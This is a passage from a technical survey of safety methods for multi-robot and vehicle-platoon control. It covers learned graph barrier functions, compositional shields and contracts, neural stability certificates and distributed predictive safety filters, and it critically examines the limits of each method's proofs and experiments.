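In this table, the density of drones rises with their number. From 64 drones upwards, each doubling of the number of drones roughly doubles the share that collide, so the number that collide roughly quadruples. The number of pairs also roughly quadruples, so the figures are consistent with a roughly constant chance of collision per pair.

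Another set of GCBF+ simulations comes closer to varying only the number of agents. In two dimensions, 256 agents moved on a 16 × 16 area and 1,024 on a 32 × 32 area, or one agent per unit of area in both tests. Zhang and colleagues report success rates above 98% for both groups with 128 obstacles. This suggests that crowding lowers the rates much more than the number of agents does, as one would hope for a local controller. The comparison is imperfect because the larger test spread the same 128 obstacles over four times the area. Even at a constant success rate, total failures increase as the group grows.

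### Comparisons with other controllers

The largest tests included only learned methods. Zhang and colleagues could not run the centralised quadratic program with more than 32 agents because the computation took too long. They stopped testing the decentralised filters and the predictive controller at 256 agents because one computer had to do the calculations for every robot. This limit is less fundamental, since each real robot would do its own calculations.

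GCBF+ clearly outperformed these methods on vehicles with nonlinear dynamics. Its success rate was 44% higher than that of InforMARL, a reinforcement-learning method that penalises collisions, for the simulated cars and 45% higher for the realistic drone model. It also did far better than the first graph barrier function, but Zhang and colleagues had removed a step from the older method in which agents exchange their planned inputs and refine them, because they say it does not work with limited actuators.

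Learned barrier functions have a less clear advantage over hand-built filters. For planar robots with limited acceleration, Zhang and colleagues also tested a pairwise barrier function based on braking distance, with full braking whenever a robot's optimization problem has no solution. Its safety rate was close to 100%, and they suspect that the remaining collisions came from the discrete time steps. But few robots reached their goals, because they kept braking. For this type of robot, learning mainly helps more agents reach their goals.

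With GCBF+, the share of agents that reached their goals also fell as the area became more crowded, while it stayed near 100% with InforMARL and the predictive controller. The goal-seeking controller cannot resolve deadlocks, and nothing else in the training encourages the agents to do so. In one simulation with 1,024 agents, about 90% reached their goals within ten times the number of steps the goal-seeking controller would have needed.

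Tests with real hardware used at most eight small drones. In 32 trials, six drones exchanged places without a collision. If the trials were independent and representative, this shows with 95% confidence that the chance of a collision in such an exchange is below 9%. A laptop computed the target accelerations for all the drones. In another test, a person moved an extra drone, mounted on a tripod, among the others. They avoided it, although the theorem does not cover an obstacle that moves arbitrarily.

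### Later versions

GCBF+ needs a model of the dynamics and a controller that already reaches the goals. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, remove both requirements. Their method, DGPPO, obtains its barrier function from simulated runs of a policy. Let m be an agent's safety margin, positive when it is safe, and define

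$$W(x_k) = \min_{l \ge k} m(x_l),$$

the smallest margin that will occur from now on if all agents follow the policy. W cannot decrease along a run, because the minimum at the next step covers fewer moments. It therefore satisfies the discrete-time barrier inequality whenever it is non-negative. The wall robot's barrier function came from the same construction, with full braking as the policy.

For many agents, the proof must also assume that each agent can compute its W from local observations alone. This is rarely exactly true, because a drone that the agent cannot yet sense may later cause the smallest margin.

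DGPPO reached safety rates close to 100% in seven simulated tasks, using the same training settings for all of them. Most tests had three agents, and one task was also run with five and seven. In another task, replacing the learned function with the plain safety margin lowered the safety rate by about 15%, which suggests that learning the function improves safety. Zhang and colleagues did not formally verify their networks, and they acknowledge that a learned function is unlikely to satisfy the barrier condition in every state.

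Bousias and colleagues use symmetry. If a group of quadrotors and everything around it rotates about the vertical axis, the correct response rotates with it. Their network first converts each neighbourhood into the agent's own frame of reference, so it learns one response for all the rotated versions. With 512 drones, this raised the safety rate from 77.8% to about 90% and cut the average number of collisions per drone from about 1.5 to 0.5. About 50 drones still collided in each run. The symmetry is exact by construction, so a verifier would need to check only one orientation of each neighbourhood, but Bousias and colleagues report no such verification.

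Other work changes how the function is trained or what it takes as input. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) combines a graph barrier function with a learned value function based on the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) addresses teams of robots that differ in how they can move. This would relax the restriction to identical agents, a step Zhang and colleagues left for future work. Allowing these differences also makes verification harder, because the barrier inequality must hold for every permitted combination of capabilities.

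Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, an extended abstract from the AAMAS conference, add such a function to reinforcement learning. They first train a policy for the task alone and freeze it. A graph network then learns a correction u′, so that each agent applies

$$u = u_{\text{task}} + \lambda u'$$

with a fixed weight λ. The correction imitates the solutions of a quadratic program, which the agents do not solve in operation. Deng and colleagues claim that their method consistently achieves zero violations. Their own results show a violation rate of 3.3%, compared with 31.2% for the task policy alone and 2.3% for MACPO, an existing method for constrained reinforcement learning. The new method did reach more of the targets, 83% compared with 73% for MACPO. The violation rate itself is hard to interpret,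 because they define it as one minus the arrival rate, yet the two published figures add up to only 86%. They report no formal verification, and without it the claim of zero violations would require the learned correction to satisfy the barrier inequality at every state that the agents visit.

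## System guarantees composed from formally verified parts

Even one neighbourhood of a learned graph barrier function can be too large to verify formally. A designer can shrink the problem by verifying that each agent stays safe if its neighbours keep within stated bounds, and then proving that all these assumptions hold together. Computer scientists call each of these conditional guarantees an assume-guarantee contract.

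If contracts rely on each other, verifying each one separately may not prove that the whole system is safe. Suppose two robots drive side by side in adjacent lanes, and each has the contract "this robot stays in its lane as long as the other stays in its own". If both swerve at the same moment, they may collide, yet neither has broken its contract, because both assumptions were false.

A one-step delay fixes this. Each contract states that if both robots have stayed in their lanes up to step k, its own robot will still be in its lane at step k + 1. If both robots start in their lanes, they are still there at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. Barrier proofs use the same idea in continuous time by showing that no first violation can occur.

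The repair works for safety but not for liveness. If two robots at a doorway each guarantee to go through some time after the other has, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. Circular guarantees of progress need another condition, such as a fixed order or an influence that shrinks each time it passes from one agent to the next.

### Shields in a fixed order

A shield is an automaton that blocks unsafe actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. To compute one, a program starts with all acceptable states and repeatedly deletes any state in which every available action might lead out of the set, until nothing changes. The shield then permits exactly the actions certain to lead to a remaining state. The method needs a finite list of states, so it rounds speeds and distances to a grid. The list grows exponentially with the number of variables.

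In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute a small shield for each agent and join the shields by contracts. In their example, a line of cars, each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once a second, it brakes or accelerates at 2 m/s², or holds its speed. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 m. If two cars collide, both stop and can no longer be controlled.

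If each car is responsible only for the gap ahead, a shield exists only for the rearmost car. Any other car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, and once disabled it cannot protect the gap ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. The rearmost car needs no such assumption. Its guarantee justifies the assumption made by the next car, and so on towards the front, so the argument is not circular.

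An initial attempt to compute a single shield for three cars, two of them controlled, was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the largest permitted gap was cut from 200 m to 50 m, the single shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At the full 200 m, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a line of ten could use a copy of it. The shielded policies caused no violations in the tests. The guarantee holds for a line of any length, whether or not the line is string stable, because each shield allows for anything the car ahead can do.

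Brorholt and colleagues leave the choice of contracts to the designer and call it an art. Their proof also requires an order in which each agent relies only on those before it. Cars in a line have such an order, but robots crossing a floor rely on one another unless someone assigns priorities.

In earlier work, a factored shield guards one region of the state space, and agents join or leave the shield as they cross the region's border. This saves little computation unless very few agents ever interact. Dynamic shields merge when agents come close, but they look only a fixed number of steps ahead and so cannot guarantee safety indefinitely. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead searches for sets of local obligations that together imply the global requirement. For example, if a doorway fits only one robot, one might use it only in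 even-numbered seconds and another only in odd-numbered seconds. Several such sets may exist, and the agents learn which certified set lets them perform best.

### One stability certificate per subsystem

Shields work on a grid of states. For continuous dynamics, Zhang and colleagues proposed NeurISS in 2023, which learns a neural Lyapunov function $V_i$ for each subsystem along with its controller. The following condition joins the functions:

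$$V_i \ge \max_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \chi_{ij}(V_j) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \dot V_i \le -\alpha_i V_i, \qquad \chi_{ij}(a) < a \ \text{ for } a > 0.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of agent i's neighbours and $\alpha_i$ is a positive constant. If $\chi_{ij}(a) = 0.8a$ and the largest value among an agent's neighbours is 1, the agent's own value may rise while it is below 0.8 but must fall when it is 0.8 or higher.

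The agent with the largest value in the network has neighbours whose values are no larger, and χ reduces those values, so the condition applies and the largest value falls. All the values therefore go to zero. These contracts are circular because neighbours rely on each other, so they need an extra condition to be sound, which is that χ shrinks its input.

The condition for each agent involves only its neighbours, so a certificate for a small network can also cover a large one. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works when every agent in the large network has a counterpart in the small one with the same dynamics and the same kind of neighbourhood. For example, a certificate for five trucks in a line uses the same function for the three in the middle. In a line of 100 trucks, the first and last correspond to the first and last of the five, and the 98 in between correspond to the third.

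NeurISS was trained on five microgrids, a power grid with eight nodes, five trucks, and four drones in formation. The truck and drone controllers were then used on 100 trucks and 100 drones without retraining, and had the lowest reported tracking errors among the methods tested. With 100 drones, NeurISS earned a reward of 44,723, far above the 26,594 of a multi-agent reinforcement learner but only about 1% above the 44,184 of a standard linear controller.

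NeurISS is a method for finding certificates, and its proofs apply only if the functions it finds are valid. Zhang and colleagues trained these functions on finite samples and did not verify them, which is why they call them candidates. The certificates also concern stability and do not rule out collisions on the way to the desired formation.

### Adding safety and formal verification

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, add both. Each agent has a Lyapunov function $V_i$, which depends on its own state, and a barrier function $h_i$, which also depends on its neighbours' states. The two must satisfy

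$$\dot V_i \le \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i(x)} \lambda_{ij} V_j, \qquad \dot h_i \ge \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i(x)} \mu_{ij} h_j.$$

The neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_i(x)$ now includes agent i itself and a limited number of the nearest agents in range, so it changes as the agents move. All weights between different agents must be non-negative. The matrix Λ of the weights $\lambda_{ij}$ must also be Hurwitz, meaning that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts.

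For safety, when every barrier value is non-negative and $h_i$ reaches zero, its own term in the sum vanishes and the neighbours' terms cannot be negative, so $h_i$ cannot fall further. For convergence, a Hurwitz matrix of this kind guarantees that some weighted sum of the $V_i$ decays exponentially. If a neighbour leaves, the bound on $\dot V_i$ loses a non-negative term, so the bound for the full matrix still holds.

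Changing neighbours causes more trouble for the barrier functions. Each $h_i$ has a fixed number of inputs, with placeholder values for missing neighbours. When a robot comes into range, its state replaces a placeholder and $h_i$ can jump below zero. GCBF+ excludes such jumps by requiring that agents at the edge of the sensing range have no influence. Zhou and colleagues do not require this, and their proof does not address the jump. The problem does not arise in a platoon with fixed neighbours.

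The certificate's two requirements, safety and arrival at the goal, can also be incompatible. If a robot has to get around a pillar, any controller that depends continuously on the state leaves at least one collision-free position from which the robot never reaches its goal. A designer has to exclude such positions, because no certificate can guarantee both safety and arrival from them.

### The training loop and its results

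Zhou and colleagues start with a controller trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating a conventional controller. They train it further together with $V_i$ and $h_i$, penalizing sampled states where a condition fails. Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks, then searches for states that violate the conditions. If it finds one, they add that state and 20 slightly altered copies to the training data and train again. The loop ends when Marabou proves that no counterexample exists, or after 100 rounds. It is not guaranteed to succeed, but if a certificate passes, its validity does not depend on which states were sampled in training.

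The conditions split into one query per agent, each covering that agent's controller. The barrier functions are harder to split this way because $h_i$ depends on the neighbours' positions. Its change over a time step therefore also depends on what the neighbours do, so a query has to include their controllers or allow for any input they might choose. Zhou and colleagues do not say which they did. As printed, the query also requires $h_i$ to be at least a small positive constant everywhere outside the unsafe set and negative everywhere inside it. No continuous function can do this, so the query they ran presumably left a gap between the two regions.

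Two systems were trained in simulation. In one, a leading robot and three followers passed three round obstacles in formation. In the other, three automated cars followed a leader. Compared with the original learned controller, the certified one raised the cars' average time to collision from 27.4 to 27.9 seconds and their tracking error by 12%. Average time to collision is a poor measure of safety in the most dangerous moments, which the barrier functions are meant to handle.

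They report times for training and verification only for the platoon.

| Following cars | Trained and verified at this size | Certificate reused from three cars |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 6 | 2 hours | not reported |
| 30 | timeout | 37 minutes |
| 300 | timeout | 37 minutes |

Doubling the number of cars doubled the number of queries but more than tripled the time. The three equal entries on the right come from a single computation for three cars. Zhou and colleagues show no simulation with 30 or 300 cars, so only a theorem about transfer supports the claim that the certificate covers them.

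### Whether the certificate transfers to larger platoons

The theorem covers a new system if some injective map τ assigns each of its agents to an agent of the certified system with the same dynamics and neighbourhood. Because no two new agents may share a counterpart, the theorem applies only to systems with at most as many agents as the certified one. It cannot extend a certificate from a platoon of three cars to a platoon of 30, for example. The accompanying text nevertheless claims that certificates carry over to larger systems.

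The proof has the same limit. It obtains the new system's matrix by deleting rows and columns from Λ, and a matrix of this type stays Hurwitz when it loses agents. It need not stay Hurwitz when it gains them. Suppose each agent in a line has weight −1 on itself and 0.6 on each adjacent agent. The largest eigenvalue for N agents is

$$-1 + 1.2\cos\frac{\pi}{N+1},$$

which is −0.15 for three agents, −0.03 for four and +0.04 for five. The certificate would be valid for three or four agents and fail for five, although every agent still satisfies its own inequality.

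The claim can probably be repaired. Zhang and colleagues use a separate map for each agent's neighbourhood, which lets many trucks share a counterpart. If the weights in each row of Λ also add up to at most −ε for a fixed positive ε, the largest $V_i$ decays at a rate of at least ε for any number of agents. The barrier functions need only non-negative weights between agents, however many agents there are. But the matching neighbourhoods would have to include the neighbours' neighbours, because $h_j$ depends on the agents around j. A platoon of a leader and three followers would then be too small to match a long one, because none of its cars has two cars on each side, as a car in the middle of a long platoon does.

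A further complication is that each car in the trained platoon shares its state with all the others. In a platoon of 300, each car would either have far more neighbours than a car in the certified platoon or need a rule for which cars to ignore. With such a rule, Zhou and colleagues would have to certify a platoon that already follows it.

### What the error terms cover

The verifier checks a learned model in steps of length T, whereas the real system moves continuously and differs from the model. Zhou and colleagues therefore require the Lyapunov inequality to hold with a margin of

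$$e_i = \tfrac12 T\,(L_V L_x + L_{\dot V})\,M_x + L_V\,\hat\varepsilon_i,$$

and they add a margin of the same form to the barrier inequality. The constants L bound how steeply the certificate, its rate of change and the dynamics can vary. $M_x$ bounds how fast the state moves, and $\hat\varepsilon_i$ is the largest error of the learned model. If all the L's are 1 and $M_x$ is 5, time steps of 0.1 s require a margin of 0.5 even for a perfect model, and steps of 0.01 s a margin of 0.05. (The proof needs $M_x$ to include the neighbours' motion, which the theorem as stated leaves out.)

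They measure $\hat\varepsilon_i$ only at the points of a grid, but the proof uses it as a bound at every state, which is invalid without a further assumption. Suppose the grid points for speed are 0.5 m/s apart and the model is exact at all of them, so the measured error is zero. If the true dynamics and the model can each change by 1.5 per m/s, in opposite directions, the error halfway between two points can be 0.75. The same group's 2025 string-stability certificates included a term for this error. Without that term, a successful verification proves the result only for the learned model. Extending the proof to the real cars requires a separate bound on the error between grid points.

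As with those earlier certificates, the margin also means that a verifier must leave out a small region around the equilibrium, so the proof shows that the agents get close to their goals but not that they converge to them exactly. Zhou and colleagues publish no values for the constants, so readers cannot tell how large this region would be.

### Constraint manifolds

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, avoid learned certificates. A learned policy gives each agent a nearby subgoal every eight time steps, and a fixed controller steers towards it safely. Their constraints have the form $h \le 0$, with the opposite sign to a barrier function. The controller adds a slack variable μ > 0 to each constraint and keeps

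$$h + \mu = 0$$

at all times, so h stays negative. The states that satisfy this equation form the constraint manifold. The slack changes at the rate $\alpha(\mu)u_\mu$, where $u_\mu$ is an artificial input and α(0) = 0. While μ is large, the slack can absorb most changes in h and the robot moves freely. As μ approaches zero, the artificial input loses its effect, and the robot's motors have to keep h from rising.

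A formula gives the required input directly, so no quadratic program is needed. In training, the formula was about 14 times as fast as a barrier filter, taking an estimated 9.4 hours instead of 137.

The theorem covers agents with decoupled dynamics, such as robots on a floor, where each agent's input moves only that agent. Each agent treats its neighbours' motion as a measured quantity and cancels the effect of that motion on h. If every agent satisfies its own constraints and starts on its manifold, the whole group is safe. No agent has to assume that its neighbours will behave safely, which would make this composition simpler than that of Zhou and colleagues, where the neighbours' certificates appear in every condition.

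For robots that control their acceleration, however, a circular dependence returns. The constraint includes a braking distance that depends on the closing speed, so its rate of change depends on the neighbour's current acceleration, but the theorem assumes that agents observe only positions and velocities. If two robots both use the method, each needs the other's acceleration to compute its own. Using the acceleration from the previous step would remove this circular dependence but make the cancellation inexact.

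The theorem also assumes that the constraints active at the boundary act on independent directions of the input. A robot in the plane has two inputs, so at most two constraints can be active. Two neighbours on exactly opposite sides, like those of the middle car in the alley, violate this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the conflict that makes groups harder to control than pairs. It also requires that the motors can deliver the computed input.

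In six simulated tasks with three agents, between 98.6% and 99.9% of the agents stayed safe. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to discrete time steps, imperfect observations, too many active constraints, and each agent considering only its three nearest neighbours and obstacles. Without further training, the safety rate stayed close to 100% with up to 21 agents on a map of the same size. If an average of 99.8% of agents stay safe in runs with 21 agents, up to about 4% of those runs contain an unsafe agent.

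According to the theorem, the controller is safe whatever subgoals it receives, but in the experiments safety depended on the subgoals. In a task that required the robots to form a line, 3.1% of them became unsafe when they headed straight for their goals, compared with 0.3% when they followed the learned policy. The policy probably kept them out of crowded situations in which the theorem's assumptions fail. Part of the measured safety therefore comes from the learned policy, which the proof does not cover.

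### What composition costs

A contract has to cover everything a neighbour is permitted to do, even things it would never do. In the shielded line of cars, speeds range from 20 m/s forwards to 10 m/s in reverse. If both cars are going 20 m/s, the car ahead could brake and then reverse at full speed, and the follower can respond only a second later. The gap would shrink by 30 m in the process, so the follower's shield does not let it hold its speed when the gap is smaller than that. A central shield that controls both cars could make them brake together, so they could drive much closer.

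A less obvious drawback of Zhou and colleagues' vector barrier functions is that an agent has less freedom when its neighbour is safer. A neighbour's term relaxes the Lyapunov condition but tightens the barrier condition, because $h_j$ is non-negative inside the safe set and adds to the right-hand side. Without the neighbour's term, an agent with a barrier value of 0.5 and a weight of −1 on itself could let that value fall at a rate of up to 0.5. If the neighbour has a barrier value of 2 and a weight of 0.2, the maximum rate drops to 0.1.

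A stricter promise by one agent can let its neighbour be less cautious, but it limits what the first agent can do. For example, if two cars travel at 20 m/s, both can brake at 5 m/s², and the follower takes one second to react, the follower needs a gap of 20 m. If the car ahead promises never to brake harder than 4 m/s², a gap of 10 m is enough, but the car ahead then needs 50 m instead of 40 m to stop for an obstacle. A third car behind them still needs a gap of 20 m, because the second car may brake at 5 m/s². If the second car makes the same promise as the first, it can no longer brake harder than the first, so the gap between them must return to 20 m. To keep every gap at 10 m, each car would have to be able to brake harder than the one ahead of it.

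## Run-time safety filters that agents compute together

If agents exchange plans while they move, each only has to allow for what its neighbours currently intend, rather than everything a contract would permit them to do, so cars can drive closer together. But the guarantee then depends on messages arriving in time and on every agent following its announced plan.

### A backup plan at every step

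Most of these methods extend the predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed for single systems with learned models. At each step, the filter takes the proposed input $u_{\text{des}}$ and looks for a plan of H steps:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \|u_{\text{des}} - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k \in S,\quad x_H \in S_f,$$

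with every input within the motors' limits. The terminal set $S_f$ contains states from which a known controller keeps the system safe forever, such as standing still. The filter changes $u_{\text{des}}$ only if no such plan can begin with it. If no new plan exists at the next step, the system follows the rest of the old one, which still ends in $S_f$.

Suppose the wall robot is 1.5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, and the filter plans one step of 0.5 s followed by full braking at 2 m/s². If the robot held its speed during the step, it would end up 0.5 m from the wall but need 1 m to stop, so the filter rejects that action. The gentlest braking the filter allows for that step is about 0.9 m/s², whereas the barrier filter in the earlier table required 1.5 m/s² at this distance.

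When the model is learned, the true trajectory stays within a tube around the planned one with a chosen probability, and the filter tightens the constraints by the width of the tube. The probability applies to all steps jointly, which is a stronger guarantee than the same probability applied to each step separately.

### Splitting the plan among neighbours

A joint plan for N agents contains N trajectories. If each agent's motion depends only on a few neighbours, the agents can divide the work of computing it, often with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Each agent plans its own trajectory and keeps a copy of the trajectories it expects from its neighbours. In every round, it solves its own small optimization problem, exchanges results with its neighbours, averages the versions of each trajectory, and increases a penalty on any remaining disagreement. Once all versions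 agree, the local plans form one joint plan.

*Distributed Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Muntwiler, Wabersich and colleagues, 2019) presents a filter of this kind for linear systems whose parts influence one another. It accepts any learned controller. The dynamics model may also be learned, but the method assumes that the model's error stays within a known bound.

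A feedback controller keeps the agents' deviations $e_i$ from the plan within a common tube,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^{\top} P_i e_i \le 1,$$

where the matrices $P_i$ set its shape. Agents can trade shares of this budget with their neighbours, which gives more room to an agent whose learned input departs further from the backup plan. But the rule that lets them trade using only local sums is restrictive. Applied to a ring of five agents, it allows no trades at all. In a chain of nine, it fixes the share of every even-numbered agent.

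A common budget also becomes more conservative as the group grows. For N identical agents that do not affect one another, the tube must include the case in which all have their largest error at once. It then includes an impossible case, in which one agent has √N times its largest error and the others have none, and the constraints must leave room for it. With 100 agents, the margin is ten times wider than necessary.

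The simulation had nine masses connected by springs and dampers. Without the filter, a linear controller standing in for a learned one pushed the second mass past its position limit. The filter kept the mass within its limit and left the eighth mass's input unchanged. Over 20 starting positions, two unsafe controllers with the filter did better on the control objective than a robust predictive controller.

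### Stopping before the agents agree

ADMM reaches medium accuracy within a few rounds but needs many more for high accuracy, as *A stochastic output-feedback MPC scheme for distributed systems* (2020) explains. That paper's safety theorem assumes an exact solution, but a real controller has to stop when its time runs out. Liu, Dimarogonas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributed model predictive control without terminal cost under inexact distributed optimization* that the plans may then violate the constraints. For example, if a car's copy of the plan for the car ahead is 0.2 m/s too fast, the gap it plans for after two seconds will be 0.4 m too large.

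One remedy is to tighten the shared constraints by the largest permitted error, as in *Distributed Model Predictive Control Under Inexact Primal-Dual Gradient Optimization* (2019). This margin need not grow with the fleet if the constraint limits the gap between two cars, but it does grow if the constraint limits the fleet's total power use, because N errors can add up. *On feasibility, stability and performance in distributed model predictive control* (Giselsson and Rantzer, 2013) adapts the tightening during the computation and stops only when a test guarantees a feasible plan. Liu and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance how many rounds this will take.

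Their own method aims to keep the plans feasible after every round. Suppose m agents share the constraint $\sum_j c_j \le d$, where $c_j$ depends on agent j's plan. Agent j enforces

$$c_j + s_j \le \frac{d}{m},$$

and computes the adjustment $s_j$ from numbers exchanged with its neighbours in such a way that all the adjustments add up to zero. Summing the local constraints then gives the original one, whether or not the adjustments have reached their best values. Stopping early costs performance but not safety. The proof covers linear agents with exactly known dynamics, and the adjustments cancel only if all agents use the same exchanged numbers.

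### Recovery after a violation

A gust or a newly arrived car can put a group in a state from which no safe plan exists, and an ordinary predictive filter then has no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, solved this problem for single systems by letting the plan violate constraints with a penalty and proving that the system returns to safety. Ohnemus and colleagues extend the idea to groups.

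They give each agent a function $h_i$ that is zero when the agent is safe and positive otherwise, the opposite orientation to the barrier functions above. These structured barrier functions must satisfy

$$h_i(x_i^{\text{next}}) \le h_i(x_i) - \Delta_i(x_i) + \beta_i, \qquad \sum_i \beta_i \le 0,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is positive whenever agent i is unsafe and $\beta_i$ depends on its neighbourhood. Agent i may become less safe if the others make up for it, because the total still falls. For example, three cars with values 0, 0 and 1 could move to 0, 0.3 and 0.5. The middle car has closed up on the car ahead to make room for the one behind.

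This cooperation can save a lot of space. A car that closes in on another at 1 m/s and brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs a gap of 1 m to match the other car's speed in time. If the car ahead also accelerates at 0.5 m/s², a gap of 0.5 m is enough.

The agents solve two joint problems at every step. The first finds the plan with the smallest total violation, and the second finds the inputs closest to the proposed ones that need no more violation than that. Ohnemus and colleagues prove that this minimum violation is a barrier function for the whole group. The plan must end in a state where the sum of the $h_i$ is at most a fixed limit. With a limit of 1 and 40 equally affected agents, each $h_i$ can be at most 0.025 in that state.

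The proof assumes a perfect model and treats robustness to model errors only qualitatively. It also allows agents to affect one another through their dynamics but not through shared constraints. This suits a line of cars, because the gap to the car ahead is part of the follower's own state. The proof does not cover a minimum-distance constraint between two robots on a floor, because that constraint depends on both robots' states.

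### Joining and leaving

Earlier protocols brought a group to a steady state before an agent could join or leave. Ohnemus and colleagues instead recompute the barrier functions in the affected neighbourhood and solve the planning problem once for the proposed new group. Their protocol accepts the change if the violation left at the end of the plan is small enough for the group to recover, and if no agent's violation along the way exceeds the tolerance that agent has set. Checking the first condition requires summing violations over the entire group. In a group of N agents, each agent can avoid the sum by checking its own violation against 1/N of the limit, but this rejects more requests.

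A car remains on the road even if its request to join is rejected. If it is moving fast and is already too close to stop when it makes the request, the certificates can only detect the problem.

In simulations with 5 and 40 cars, every controller commanded an acceleration of 10 m/s², twice what the motors could deliver, and two cars started in contact with the cars ahead of them. Both platoons recovered. ADMM took 15 rounds on average to find the plan with the smallest violation. The central solver's computing time grew with the number of cars, while the distributed solver's time stayed roughly constant. But the distributed time is idealised because it adds up the slowest agent's computing time in each round and leaves out communication.

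The hardware test used four miniature cars, a planning horizon of 40 steps of 0.1 s each, and a 100 Hz control loop. Gaps between cars had to stay between 0.8 and 1.4 m. One car joined from behind at high speed after 47 seconds. The leader left at 59 seconds and rejoined at the back at 78 seconds. Both arrivals caused temporary violations of the distance and speed limits, and the platoon recovered each time.

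This is good evidence that recovery works on real cars despite model errors. It provides little evidence about distributed computation, because central solvers did the optimisation. Ohnemus and colleagues also switched off the joining protocol and admitted every request. They report that both certificates would have held, although they did not enforce one of the assumptions behind the certificates.

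### Communication graphs that change

Robots with short-range radios gain and lose neighbours as they move, even if nobody joins or leaves. Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies*, handle this with auxiliary variables that change much faster than the robots move. Let $a_i(u_i)$ be robot i's half of a pair's barrier condition, so that the pair is safe if $a_i + a_j \ge 0$. The two robots enforce

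$$a_i(u_i) \ge z_i - z_j, \qquad a_j(u_j) \ge z_j - z_i.$$

Adding the two robots' constraints gives the original condition for any values of the auxiliary variables $z_i$ and $z_j$, which shift responsibility between the robots. To prevent jumps in the updates, each constraint is multiplied by a weight of $e^{-1/(d_c - d)}$, where $d$ is the distance between the robots and $d_c$ is the radio range. However, multiplying an inequality by a positive number does not change which inputs satisfy it. A constraint that already restricts the robots at the edge of the range would therefore still switch on abruptly, but the proof assumes that the computed inputs vary continuously.

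The theorem states that the robots never collide and that their network stays connected. If the auxiliary variables are fast enough and start close to their ideal values, the robots also reach their target regions to any chosen accuracy. Connectivity depends on the positions of all the robots, but the theorem assumes that each robot has instant access to a function that measures connectivity. Distributed algorithms can estimate this function, and Cheng and colleagues assume that the estimates are accurate enough.

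The proof also assumes that each robot's problem has a solution for all values of the auxiliary variables. This cannot hold as written, because no motor of limited strength can satisfy robot i's constraint if $z_i - z_j$ is large enough. The proof would need a bound on these variables.

With N robots, each robot stores about 4N numbers, four for every other robot and a few of its own. For 1,000 robots, this is about 4,000 numbers per robot, which takes up negligible memory. Each robot sends only its state and six auxiliary numbers to each neighbour in range, so its traffic depends on how many robots are nearby and not directly on N. But each robot needs a list of all the others at the start, and the method has no procedure for robots that join later. In the simulation, which had five robots and seven obstacles, the network stayed connected as links formed and broke.

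### What the messages cost in time

Suppose each of the two joint problems in the filter of Ohnemus and colleagues takes 15 rounds, for a total of 30 rounds per control step. The table shows how far a car travels at 20 m/s before the agents have a new plan, for different delays per round.

| Delay per round | Time for 30 rounds | Distance at 20 m/s | Fits a 0.1 s step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 30 ms | 0.6 m | yes |
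| 5 ms | 150 ms | 3 m | no |
| 20 ms | 600 ms | 12 m | no |

If two cars have equal brakes and the follower learns of the leader's braking only through the new plan, the follower needs this distance as an extra gap. Running at 100 Hz, as in the miniature-car test, would require each round to take at most a third of a millisecond, including computation.

The number of rounds may also grow with the platoon. If each round carries information across one link, information from the first car reaches only the sixteenth after 15 rounds. This delay is harmless as long as distant cars barely affect each other. But the recovery certificate needs a sum over every car, and passing it along a line of 300 cars at 5 ms per link takes about 1.5 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 30 m.

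The auxiliary variables of Cheng and colleagues avoid rounds but require frequent messages. With the paper's settings, the variables respond within about 4 ms if time is measured in seconds, so robots that exchanged messages every 100 ms would be far from the continuous exchange that the proof assumes.

### Lost messages and uncooperative agents

A platoon of 40 cars has 39 links, so 30 rounds of communication in both directions take 2,340 messages per control step. If one message in 100,000 is lost, about one step in 43 has a loss, or one every four seconds at ten steps per second. Resending a lost message adds delay.

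When a new plan fails to arrive, a single system can continue with its old one. In a group of cars, one car might switch to the new plan while its neighbour continues with the old one, and the two plans may not be safe together. Confirmation messages cannot completely solve this, because the last one can also get lost. A designer can require each new plan to be safe alongside the neighbours' old plans as well as their new ones, but this makes the cars more cautious.

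*Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) notes that studies of safety under delay generally assume no messages are lost. It treats delay and loss together for the links between controllers, sensors and actuators. When messages between agents are delayed or lost, the agents' plans can also become mismatched.

An agent that ignores the protocol causes more trouble than a lost message. In the example above, the car behind counted on the car ahead to accelerate. If that car does not, the car behind needs 0.5 m more than it has. A false report can also invalidate the recovery certificate, because one understated violation may bring the sum below the limit. The proofs of Ohnemus and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues both assume that every agent applies the input it computed.

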